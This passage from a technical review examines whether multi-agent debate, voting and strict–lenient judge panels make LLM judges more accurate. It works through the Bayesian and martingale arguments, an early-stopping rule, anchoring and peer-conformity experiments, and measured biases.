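Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that debate is more accurate than voting. It rests on the idea of a latent concept, meaning a way of understanding the item. In the quiz answer about Norwegian winters, a judge might understand the seasons correctly, or it might hold the common belief that the Earth is farthest from the sun in winter. The judge can't observe which concept is the true one, so it assigns each a probability. When it reads its peers' responses $z_1,\dots,z_n$ to an item $x$, it updates the probability of each concept $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

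$$P(\theta\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

The proof assumes that:

- a judge's response depends only on the concept it has in mind and on its own parameters;
- the true concept leads to the right verdict more often than any false one;
- the item itself is more probable under the true concept than under any false one;
- every judge gives every concept some probability at the start;
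- the judges' responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed;
- at least one response in the opening round fits the true concept better than any false one.

From these assumptions, Hu and colleagues argue that a single well-reasoned response shifts the others towards the truth, so accuracy rises in every round and the final verdict is more accurate than the opening vote.

The independence assumption is the hardest to defend when judges share errors. The product in the formula treats each response as new evidence. If a wrong response is twice as likely under a false concept as under the true one, seven such responses multiply the odds in favour of the false concept by 128. But if the judges all repeat one misconception, the seven responses provide little more evidence than one, and the odds should only roughly double. A panel that updates this way therefore becomes very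 confident in its shared mistake.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not be independent if they copy one another or share strong biases, but they defend the assumption of independence for judges that respond in parallel. Parallel responses can still depend on each other because, from the second round on, every judge has read the same earlier arguments. The seven judges are also copies of one model, so they share its misconceptions.

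The proof also assumes that at least one opening response fits the true concept, and that the question seems more natural to the model under the true concept than under a false one. Both assumptions can fail on the items where a panel most needs help. The first may fail when all the judges share a misconception, and the second can fail when a question is written to trigger a false belief, as those in TruthfulQA are. A single run of Gemma 3 4B answered 40.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers.

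The proof has a further problem that doesn't depend on shared errors. It shows that adding a well-reasoned response improves the odds of the true concept compared with leaving that response out. It doesn't follow, as the proof claims, that any panel with such a response does better than any panel without one. Suppose a panel has one well-reasoned response that is twice as likely under the true concept, and six others that are each three times as likely under a false one. Together they multiply the odds of the true concept by $2/3^6$, or about 0.003. A panel of seven vague responses, none of them well-reasoned, can do much better. If each favours the false concept only slightly, with a factor of 0.9, together they multiply the odds of the true concept by about 0.48.

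The last step compares debate with voting. Hu and colleagues bound the accuracy of the opening vote by the average accuracy of the individual judges plus a small discrepancy, which they say becomes negligible for large panels or well-calibrated judges. This contradicts Condorcet's theorem. Seven independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 87% of the time, so the discrepancy is 17 points, and it grows as the panel gets larger. It is small only when the judges' errors overlap almost completely, which the independence assumption rules out. The argument could show at most that debate improves the average judge, not that it beats a vote.

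### Deciding when to stop

Ten rounds of debate among seven judges take a lot of compute, so Hu and colleagues designed a rule for stopping early. After round $t$, they count the number $S^t$ of the $k=7$ judges that are right on each item, then fit a formula to the distribution of $S^t$ across the benchmark.

If every judge had the same probability $\psi$ of being right on every item, the counts would follow a binomial distribution. But some items are harder than others. A Beta-Binomial distribution allows for this by first drawing $\psi$ from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and then drawing the count. The probability that exactly $s$ of the $k$ judges are right is then an average over all values of $\psi$:

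$$P(S^t=s)=\binom{k}{s}\int_0^1 \psi^{s}(1-\psi)^{k-s}f(\psi)\,d\psi,$$

where $f$ is the Beta curve, whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Hu and colleagues mix two such distributions, written BB, with weight $w^t$ on the first:

$$S^t\sim w^t\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_1^t,\beta_1^t)+(1-w^t)\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_2^t,\beta_2^t).$$

The mixture suits debates because the judges soon tend to be either all correct or all incorrect on an item. On JudgeBench, this was true of most items after two rounds with seven judges.

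To see whether the debate is still changing anything, the rule compares the fitted curves for $\psi$ in successive rounds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative versions $F^t$ and $F^{t-1}$:

$$D_t=\sup_{\psi\in[0,1]}\left|F^t(\psi)-F^{t-1}(\psi)\right|.$$

The debate stops once $D_t$ has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. This happened after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and benchmark. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 points compared with running all ten rounds.

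With Gemini, the adaptive debates took between four and eight rounds, although Hu and colleagues say the rule uses fewer rounds than a fixed three-round debate. In their results, the adaptive debates were only 0.03 to 0.61 points more accurate than the three-round ones, so stopping after three rounds would have kept most of the benefit.

The rule is also limited in practice because counting the correct judges requires knowing the right answers. A user could run it on a labelled sample and then use the resulting number of rounds for new items. A user could also track how many judges prefer the first response, which needs no labels, but the published results don't cover that version. Either way, a stable distribution only means that the judges' verdicts have stopped changing, and all seven could still be wrong.

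### Why debate might change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) also uses a Bayesian model but reaches the opposite conclusion. It models a judge's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible verdict. The judge draws a ball to decide its verdict. After reading its peers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each verdict it has seen.

Suppose a judge starts with 6 balls for the right verdict and 4 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right verdict is 0.6. It reads five verdicts, including its own, from judges with the same belief. Its belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five are right and falls to 6/15, or 0.4, if all five are wrong. On average, three of the five are right, which leaves its belief at 9/15, or 0.6.

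The general argument is equally short. Let $p$ be the judge's belief in the right verdict, $A$ its number of balls, and $m$ the number of verdicts it reads, of which $c$ are right. If its peers' average belief is also $p$, the expected value of $c$ is $mp$, and the expected new belief is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap+mp}{A+m} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. If the number of correct judges in a debate is a martingale, the expected number of judges who move from wrong to right (rescue) equals the expected number who move from right to wrong (spoiling).

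This result depends on strong assumptions. The judges count verdicts without weighing the reasons or confidence behind them, so a careful proof has the same influence as a guess. Each judge's belief must also match the average belief of the peers it reads, which holds when identical judges all read one another. For judges with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a measure of the group's collective belief.

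Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the gain from multi-agent debate. Their model also implies that debate can make the panel's vote less accurate, because their theorem covers only the average judge's accuracy, which debate leaves unchanged. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If they debate until they always agree, the panel is right only 70% of the time, like each judge, because the judges no longer make the independent errors that made the vote useful.

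Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on seven benchmarks with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of debate rounds and which agents could read each other's responses. With Qwen, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best debate setting and 72.1% for a single run. With Llama, the averages were 72.4% for voting, 69.9% for the best debate setting and 62.0% for a single run. Debate produced no gain for a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, on the two benchmarks they tried it on.

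Arithmetic problems account for much of this difference. On one set of 100 sums, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, while a three-round debate in which every agent read all the others was right 67% of the time. Without the two arithmetic benchmarks, a two-round debate of this kind averaged 70.3% for Qwen and the vote averaged 69.1%. For Llama, the debate averaged 64.7% and the vote 66.1%. These averages are roughly what the theorem predicts for the average agent, but they don't show a general advantage for voting.

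Only one of the seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote* involves judging. The agents had to choose the more helpful and less harmful response in 300 pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. Their vote was right on 48.7% of pairs with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, no better than chance. Some debates reached 54%, but with 300 pairs the standard error is almost 3 points. The paper is therefore much better evidence about question answering than about judging.

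Choi and colleagues had each agent keep its answer permanently once it had given the right one, which reduces the spoil rate to zero. In a five-round debate, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the vote's accuracy. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but this may be the paper's most useful experiment for judges. Agents rescue many wrong answers, but in ordinary debate they spoil so many right ones that the benefit disappears.

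Without the answer key, the obvious substitute is the majority answer. Choi and colleagues either told agents to keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority or had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes improved on ordinary debate, but the better one averaged 76.3% after two rounds, just below the plain vote. Following the majority also can't correct the items that most judges get wrong, which are the only ones where debate could improve on the vote.

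*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) drops the assumption that all verdicts have equal influence. If judges give more weight to confident peers, and confident peers are more often right, the expected belief in the right verdict rises from round to round. In the urn example, if the three right verdicts add 1.2 balls each and the two wrong ones add 0.8 each, the belief rises from 0.6 to 9.6/15.2, or about 0.63. Starting with more varied answers can also help, without changing the debate itself, by raising the chance that at least one judge has the right answer.

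The main difference between the two theories is that Hu and colleagues assume a correct argument persuades better than an incorrect one, while Choi and colleagues assume correctness makes no difference. The experiments suggest that the effect of correctness depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate of the four models on most of Hu and colleagues' benchmarks, became more accurate with debate on all six, while debate badly misled Llama 3.1 8B on one of the easier ones. Judges' confidence could also raise or lower accuracy. A judge with a common misconception may be very sure of it, and giving its verdict more weight would then make the panel less accurate.

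### Small judges that already have the answer

*SLMJury* tested debate under less favourable conditions. Its judges checked a solution against a reference answer, and the better ones were already close to 90% accurate before debating. Some of its three-judge panels combined different models, while others used one model at three levels of randomness. Each debate lasted up to five rounds.

No debating panel matched its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 86.92%, 0.69 points below a single copy, and three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, 0.77 points below a single copy. The best panel of different models scored 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. The test was large enough that even the smallest of these losses is unlikely to be due to chance.

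The accuracy losses can't all be attributed to debate, because a panel of different models includes weaker judges that might have outvoted the strongest one even without debate. Panels made up of a single model are better evidence of debate's effect because their members have similar ability. Their losses are smaller, and added randomness may account for part of them.

High starting accuracy makes such losses likely. Judging alone, Qwen3-4B was right on 87.81% of items, so to improve accuracy, debate would have to correct wrong verdicts at more than seven times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. *SLMJury* also attributes the losses to verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", which give judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread more easily than a correction. The result applies to small judges with an answer key. A panel comparing two essays has much more to discuss and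 usually more errors to correct.

Starting accuracy only partly explains how debate changes accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini's accuracy on BIG-Bench rose slightly from 81.5%, while Llama's fell heavily from 81.8%. Qwen lost 3.9 points on TruthfulQA despite starting at 62.4%. Explaining these differences would require the rescue and spoil rates, which can't be calculated from the accuracies before and after debate.

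### More consistent judges and the cost of debate

Panels can also make judgments more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency without human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders. The first score is how often the preference changes when the answers swap places. The second is how many preferences would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

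Multi-agent panels improved performance on these measures by up to 15%. A cheaper method, in which a single judge writes its own scoring criteria first, did about as well. It reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1% and inconsistency in the rankings by 11.0%.

Across individual models, these consistency scores correlate strongly with accuracy on labelled benchmarks, at 0.79 to 0.89. But a panel can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer, whether or not it is better, is perfectly consistent. Debate makes this problem worse because it pushes judges towards agreement, as with the panels that ended up unanimously wrong on JudgeBench.

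None of the main comparisons between debate and voting gives both methods the same amount of computation. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the vote takes 7 model calls, while a debate that runs for all ten rounds takes 77. The later calls also require more computation because their prompts include other judges' responses. On JudgeBench, the responses of six peers add roughly 1,050 tokens to a Gemma prompt of about 1,150. Choi and colleagues' votes use 5 calls and their debates 15 to 30, so equal computation could only strengthen the case for voting there. In *SLMJury*, a single judge using one call outperforms a debate that uses up to 18.

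Where debate does help, it's unclear whether the same computation would improve accuracy more if used another way. Seventy more votes from the same model would probably add little, since they would repeat its misconceptions. Using a better model as the judge is a stronger alternative. On all four of Hu and colleagues' text benchmarks, one run of Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than a full debate among seven copies of any of the smaller models. Its lead over the best of those debates was 4 points on JudgeBench and between 7 and 11 points on the other three benchmarks.

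## A strict and a lenient judge revising their scores

Most of the debates described so far ended in a choice between fixed options, one of which was right, and debate sometimes helped on those tasks. Essays have no single correct score, so two judges can differ by a point without either being wrong, and they can settle the difference by agreeing on a score in between. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested whether judges who revise their scores this way end up closer to human raters.

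### Two judges and five rounds

The first task was to score 600 Korean essays, 100 on each of six topics, for content, organization and expression. Each reference score was the average of two trained human raters' scores. The second task used 700 summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that three annotators had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. All scores ran from 1 to 5.

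Six models served as judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 in two (9 and 27 billion). Each model played every role in its own panel, at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. The panel worked as follows:

1. A strict judge and a lenient judge score the text separately and give reasons. The strict judge's prompt tells it to assume that the text has flaws, while the lenient judge's prompt tells it to give credit where it can.
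2. Each judge reads the other's latest scores and reasons, then keeps or revises its own scores. The judges do this four times.
3. The mean of the two final scores is the panel's score.

Song and colleagues compared this panel with a single judge, then tested its parts separately. They ran the strict and lenient judges alone to see what each prompt does without any exchange. They replaced both with neutral judges to see what the exchange does without opposed roles. They also had the strict and lenient judges read each other's reasons with the scores hidden, to test for anchoring, the tendency to pull an estimate towards a number one has just seen.

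The table averages the results over the six models. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical distance between the judge's score and the human score, with extra weight on large misses. Lower is better. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 when the judge puts the texts in the same order as the human raters and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Design | Essays, RMSE | Essays, $\rho$ | Summaries, RMSE | Summaries, $\rho$ |
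|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Two neutral judges, revising | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, revising | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

The single judge beat all three panels on both measures, though its lead over the neutral pair on summaries is tiny. The strict–lenient panel trailed its own lenient member by even more, with an RMSE 0.35 higher on essays and 0.32 higher on summaries. Some of the lenient judge's success is probably luck, because the human raters were generous, averaging 3.49 on essays and 4.29 on summaries. A prompt that raises a judge's scores therefore brings them closer to the human scores whether or not the judge reads more carefully.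 The lenient judge ranked the texts slightly worse than the single judge did.

The overall loss from strict–lenient revision is statistically significant on both tasks ($p < 0.0001$), but it wasn't universal. On essays, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 4B performed almost exactly as well in the panel as alone. On summaries, Gemma 3 12B improved from 0.575 to 0.490. The significance tests apply only to these six models, so they don't show how other models would behave.

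### Why the consensus sits near the strict judge

The panel's mean score ended up below the midpoint of the two judges' separate scores, where it would have stayed if they had moved the same distance toward each other. The lenient judge's means and the midpoints below follow from the score shifts Song and colleagues report.

| Mean score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
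| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Midpoint of strict and lenient | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Strict and lenient, revising | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.77 | 3.67 |

Song and colleagues call this strict-stance dominance. Averaging the two separate scores would give the same result only if the strict judge's score had about 80% of the weight on essays and 71% on summaries.

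If the strict judge raises its score by $u$ and the lenient judge lowers its score by $d$, the panel's mean changes by $(u-d)/2$. On essays the mean fell by about 0.25 points, so the lenient judge lowered its score by about half a point more than the strict judge raised its own. Their final scores were an average of 0.18 points apart. If they started from the scores they gave alone, the strict judge raised its score by at most 0.26 points and the lenient judge lowered its score by at least 0.58.

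Song and colleagues also say that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. That figure is misleading because it measures both effects against the human ratings, which were already higher than the single judge's scores. Measured against the single judge, the strict prompt lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the two effects were about equal (0.26 down and 0.29 up), but the consensus still ended nearer the strict judge, so the imbalance there must come from the revision itself.

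The revision prompts are one likely cause of the pull towards the strict judge. For essays, the strict judge "may raise" a score it set too low, while the lenient judge is told to lower any high score it gave without evidence. The summary prompts are more balanced, and the pull was weaker there, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. Another possible cause is that both judges must ignore claims they can't verify in the text. A lenient judge arguing that little is wrong has less evidence to cite than a strict judge who has found a missing conclusion or a false statement.

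In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), models that reviewed research with a suggested score in the prompt corrected that score more readily when it was too low than when it was too high, and their written reasons shifted along with the score. This makes it more likely that the downward drift in *Beyond Consensus* comes from its roles and prompts than from a general tendency of the models.

### Hiding the numbers

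Anchoring does not seem to have caused the low scores, because hiding the numbers moved the panel further from the human raters. RMSE rose on both tasks, the final gap between the judges more than doubled, and the panel's mean fell to about the level of the strict judge alone. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 27B did slightly better on essays with the numbers hidden, but their judges also ended further apart.

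Song and colleagues conclude that the scores help the judges coordinate. This is plausible, since a judge giving a reason usually names a fault without saying how serious it is. In the quiz example, "the answer gets the Earth's distance from the sun wrong" could come with a score of 6 or 3. A lenient judge that reads only the sentence may assume the worst, but one that also sees the 6 knows the critic thought the fault was modest.

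But the test has two weaknesses. Song and colleagues replaced every number in the judges' reasons with a placeholder, including numbers that weren't scores. If a judge objected to a wrong casualty figure in a news summary, the placeholder would have removed that figure from the objection, so some of the damage may come from lost evidence. They also hid scores only between strict and lenient judges, and two neutral judges might still anchor on each other's scores.

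*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that seeing an earlier score can distort a judge's verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed.

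GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to learning that the text had failed before, rather than anchoring on the earlier score in the usual sense. On one creative-writing text, it reacted almost identically to earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9, although an ordinary anchor should pull less when it is closer to the judge's own estimate. The effect was hard to remove by prompting. On a summarization text, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the note left the drop about the same (0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63.

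In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. When Kapetanovic and colleagues presented a wrong label as an earlier verdict, the model switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly. A warning did help in this experiment, where accuracy fell from 76% to 68% without it but stayed at 74% with it.

These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. A random score can only mislead because it contains no information about the text, whereas a peer's score comes from reading the same text. Hiding the peer's score therefore removes any information it gives about quality, along with any bias it introduces.

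### What neutral revision gained

Removing the opposed roles recovered most of the lost accuracy, but two neutral judges were still no more accurate on average than one. On summaries, their RMSE was 0.005 higher than the single judge's, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.32$). On essays it was 0.089 higher, but Song and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

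Gemma 3 12B accounts for nearly three quarters of the average increase in error on essays. Its error rose from 0.643 alone to 1.035 as a neutral pair, which is worse than its strict–lenient panel. Without this model, the average increase would be 0.028. Qwen3.5 27B's error fell by about 0.07 on each task, and Gemma 3 27B improved slightly on essays. On summaries, neutral revision lowered the error for three models and raised it for three.

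The neutral judges and the single judge also had different prompts, which complicates the comparison. The single judge's prompt for summaries asks for a "strict and consistent" evaluator, while the neutral prompt explicitly rules out a strict or lenient bias. As Song and colleagues point out, a strict prompt puts the single judge at a disadvantage, so its lead over the strict–lenient panel is, if anything, understated. The same disadvantage makes the neutral pair look better, and with matching prompts the pair might have lost to the single judge on summaries instead of nearly tying.

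The neutral judges also had little new information to exchange. They were the same model with the same prompt at temperature zero, so their opening scores must have been nearly identical, and the exchange was close to having one judge reread its own work four times. Judges that make different errors might gain more from an exchange.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested that idea with larger and more varied models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities, such as originality and emotion. The models then read one another's assessments and could revise their scores where they disagreed. The rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the six qualities, was 0.36 after this debate and 0.33 for a majority vote of the same three models. A difference of 0.03 on 200 texts is probably noise, and the vote was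 no better than the best single model on each quality.

### Agreement without accuracy

After four revisions, the strict and lenient versions of Qwen3.5 27B differed by 0.002 points on essays, the closest agreement of any model, but they also had the highest error, with an RMSE of 1.281. The two versions of Gemma 3 4B never came close to agreeing and finished 0.56 points apart. One scored a little high and the other a little low, so their mean stayed near the human average, and their RMSE was 0.600. Agreement isn't a sign of error either, since Gemma 3 27B's judges converged and remained accurate. Accuracy depends on where the judges converge, which the gap between their scores doesn't show.

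Each member of a panel can also agree with the few others it sees while the panel as a whole disagrees. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) arranged 50 copies of a model in a ring, where each saw only its neighbours' estimates of a time of day. With GPT-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours always ended up with similar estimates, but the panel's estimates still spanned the whole clock. In a related task, the copies scored short passages and saw only their neighbours' scores. Changing which copies saw each other's scores made agreement more uniform, but the study had no human ratings to show whether the scores had improved.

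How easily a panel can be repaired depends on the type of error it makes. On essays, the strict–lenient panel made from Qwen3.5 27B scored 1.17 points below the human average, and this offset accounts for more than 80% of its squared error. Its rank correlation was 0.527, close to the single judge's 0.534, so adding a constant to its scores would fix most of the problem. GPT-4o-mini's panel also scored about a point too low, but its rank correlation fell from 0.516 to 0.315, and adding a constant would not change how it ranks the essays.

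Estimating that constant requires some human scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Human scores for 30 to 100 essays were enough to correct most of the correctable error.

### Other ways to divide the roles

Song and colleagues tested only one pair of roles, with two judges and models of modest size. When they gave the roles to different models, the choice of strict judge mattered a great deal. RMSE on essays was 0.746 with Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5 9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles swapped. Gemma 3 27B alone had an RMSE of 0.528, lower than any of the four mixed panels.

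A critic can cause similar trouble without being told to be harsh. When Ma and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a critic prompted to disagree, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped fell from 79% to 67% after one round, and the second round didn't restore it.

Giving judges different things to look for may work better than giving them different levels of severity. The gains in *ChatEval*, for example, depended on giving the judges different roles. Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, report the clearest gain on essays. Four evaluators, with roles such as teacher and writing coach, each wrote a rubric and scored three traits of a school essay. They then discussed their scores, and a moderator set the final score.

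With GPT-4.1-mini, agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.364 for a single judge to about 0.44 for the four evaluators without discussion and 0.483 with it. Quadratic weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa in which large disagreements count most. Discussion improved the result on seven of the eight essay topics. But one model wrote the whole discussion in a single response, playing each evaluator in turn, so no judge had to defend a score against another judge's independent reading. The same step also included the moderator, which Jang and colleagues did not test without the discussion. The gain could therefore come mostly from the moderator weighing twelve separate trait scores rather than from the exchange of arguments.

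## The same answer judged with and without others' opinions

A judge may change its score after reading other opinions because it found something new in the answer or because it conformed to those opinions. Experiments on whole panels rarely separate these causes. Separating them is harder when the judge evaluates a group of models that talk to one another, because their discussion can change both the answer and the judge's opinion of it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated these effects by having each judge rate the same answer twice, once with the discussion visible and once with it hidden.

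### Blind and informed ratings

The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model answers a question in one to three sentences, such as what happens to people who often crack their knuckles.
2. The model answers again. In some trials it sees nothing new. In others it first reads the views of six named people. All six give the correct answer, all six give the same wrong one (arthritis), or they split three against three.
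3. A judge reads the question and the second answer, then rates the answer's truthfulness from 1 to 5. This is the blind rating.
4. The judge rates the same answer again with the six views in its prompt. This is the informed rating.

Differences between the second answers show how the six peers affected the answering model. The blind and informed ratings are of the same answer, word for word, so differences between them show how the peers affected the judge. Doctors who assess patients in clinical trials often aren't told who received which treatment, so that knowing it can't influence their assessments.

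Four open models from 2024 both answered questions and judged answers: Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the benchmarks TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science), with 500 from each. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

### How peers changed the answers

To measure how peers' opinions affected the answers, Guerra and colleagues used a separate classifier that estimates the probability that an answer supports the chosen wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, this probability averaged 14.2% without peers, 9.0% when all six peers were correct, and 32.6% when all six were wrong. On the other two benchmarks, wrong peers raised it from about 14% to 32–35%, while correct peers lowered it by less than one percentage point.

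Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead a model much more than correct peers help it, but on another of their measures, correct peers helped slightly more than wrong peers hurt. A second classifier, which estimates whether a TruthfulQA answer is true, gave an average of 80% without peers, 91% with correct peers and 71% with wrong ones. False endorsement starts at 14%, so it can rise much more than it can fall. It also tracks only one wrong claim, so it doesn't count any improvement that comes from dropping a different mistake.

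The 32.6% figure also depends on who the peers were. In the half of the trials where one of the six people had a senior job title, wrong peers raised false endorsement to 39.7%, compared with 25.5% in the other half. Judges who couldn't see the peers rated the resulting answers 0.07 to 0.15 points lower when the same content came from named people than when it appeared as plain text. Repeating the plain text six times made almost no difference.

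### A parameter for each judge's response

To compare the judges, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Each answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ that nobody observes. The tendency of judge $j$ to rate it highly is

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i,$$

where the last term applies only to informed ratings. The parameter $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and $\beta_j$ is how severe it is. The number $d_i$ is $+1$ if all six peers were correct, $0$ if they were split and $-1$ if all were wrong. That leaves $\gamma_j$, which measures how the judge responds to seeing the peers.

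A set of cutpoints $\kappa_k$, common to all judges, then turns this tendency into a rating:

$$P(\text{rating} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu_{ij}-\kappa_k)}}.$$

Mistral's $\gamma$ on TruthfulQA is $+0.637$. If it has a 50% chance of giving an answer at least a 4 when no peers are shown, that chance rises to 65% with six correct peers and falls to 35% with six wrong ones. Gemma's $\gamma$ is $-0.327$, so from the same 50%, its chance falls to 42% with six correct peers and rises to 58% with six wrong ones.

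| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | n/a | n/a |

The values for the two OpenAI judges come from separate fits, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with the rest. The signs seem reliable, though. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen's value is compatible with zero. When Guerra and colleagues removed the ratings that judges gave to answers from their own model family, no open judge's sign changed on any benchmark.

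These opposite signs affect measurements of how much wrong peers harm a group of models. An informed Mistral judge widens the score gap between groups with correct peers and groups with wrong ones, while an informed Gemma judge narrows it. Two researchers could therefore evaluate identical answers and disagree about the size of the harm because they chose different judges.

$\gamma$ doesn't measure conformity, as Guerra and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that Mistral is a conformist or Gemma a contrarian. When all the peers are wrong, a judge that favours whatever they believe overrates answers that adopted their mistake and underrates answers that resisted it. If most answers resisted, its average rating falls and $\gamma$ is positive, but the same judge would have a negative $\gamma$ if most answers gave in. The model also assumes that a three-three split has no effect on ratings,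 so it can't describe a judge that becomes harsher whenever it sees a discussion.

The experiment also doesn't show whether judges should see their peers' opinions, because Guerra and colleagues measured how far informed ratings moved from blind ones but not which were more accurate.

### Disagreement among blind judges

Even without seeing others' opinions, the four open judges agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.235 across the three benchmarks. Researchers who label texts by hand usually want at least 0.67. Some of the disagreement may only reflect some judges scoring more harshly than others, which needn't affect how a judge ranks the answers.

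But the judges also had trouble recognizing correct answers. When they rated the benchmarks' own correct answers without being told which were correct, they gave a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. Correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. With the correct answer in the prompt as a reference, the share rose to 97.5% and the gap between the averages grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. These figures overstate the improvement, because the judge was comparing each correct answer with itself. Guerra and colleagues used the ratings made with a reference to set the quality scale in their statistical model, although the judges had no reference in the main experiment.

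The results apply only indirectly to judge panels. The peers were simulated, and the judges were outside observers with no earlier verdict to defend. The peers also gave opinions on the question, whereas panel members see one another's verdicts on the answer. Those verdicts can be more informative, but they can also mislead, as the invented earlier scores used by Kapetanovic and colleagues did.

A judge can check the evidence, get the facts right, and still reach the wrong verdict after seeing someone else's opinion. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with tools to inspect a database migration confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, both with and without a false opinion from a supposed expert. It scored the work 0.99 without the opinion, but with it, the judge gave a score of 0.70 and failed the work.

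### Biases during debate and under a meta-judge

In a debate, the opinions come from other judges that have read the same answers. Ma and colleagues, who paired a judge with a critic prompted to disagree, tested how this affects four biases. They ran each evaluation on the original prompt and again on a version with one change, then counted how often the verdict stayed the same. The changes were:

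- swapping the order of the two answers (position bias);
- lengthening one answer without improving it much (verbosity bias);
- stating that most people prefer one of the answers (bandwagon bias);
- asking the judge to reason through the task before comparing the answers, which Ma and colleagues call chain-of-thought bias.

Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of judge and critic on 919 pairs of answers from two datasets. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025.

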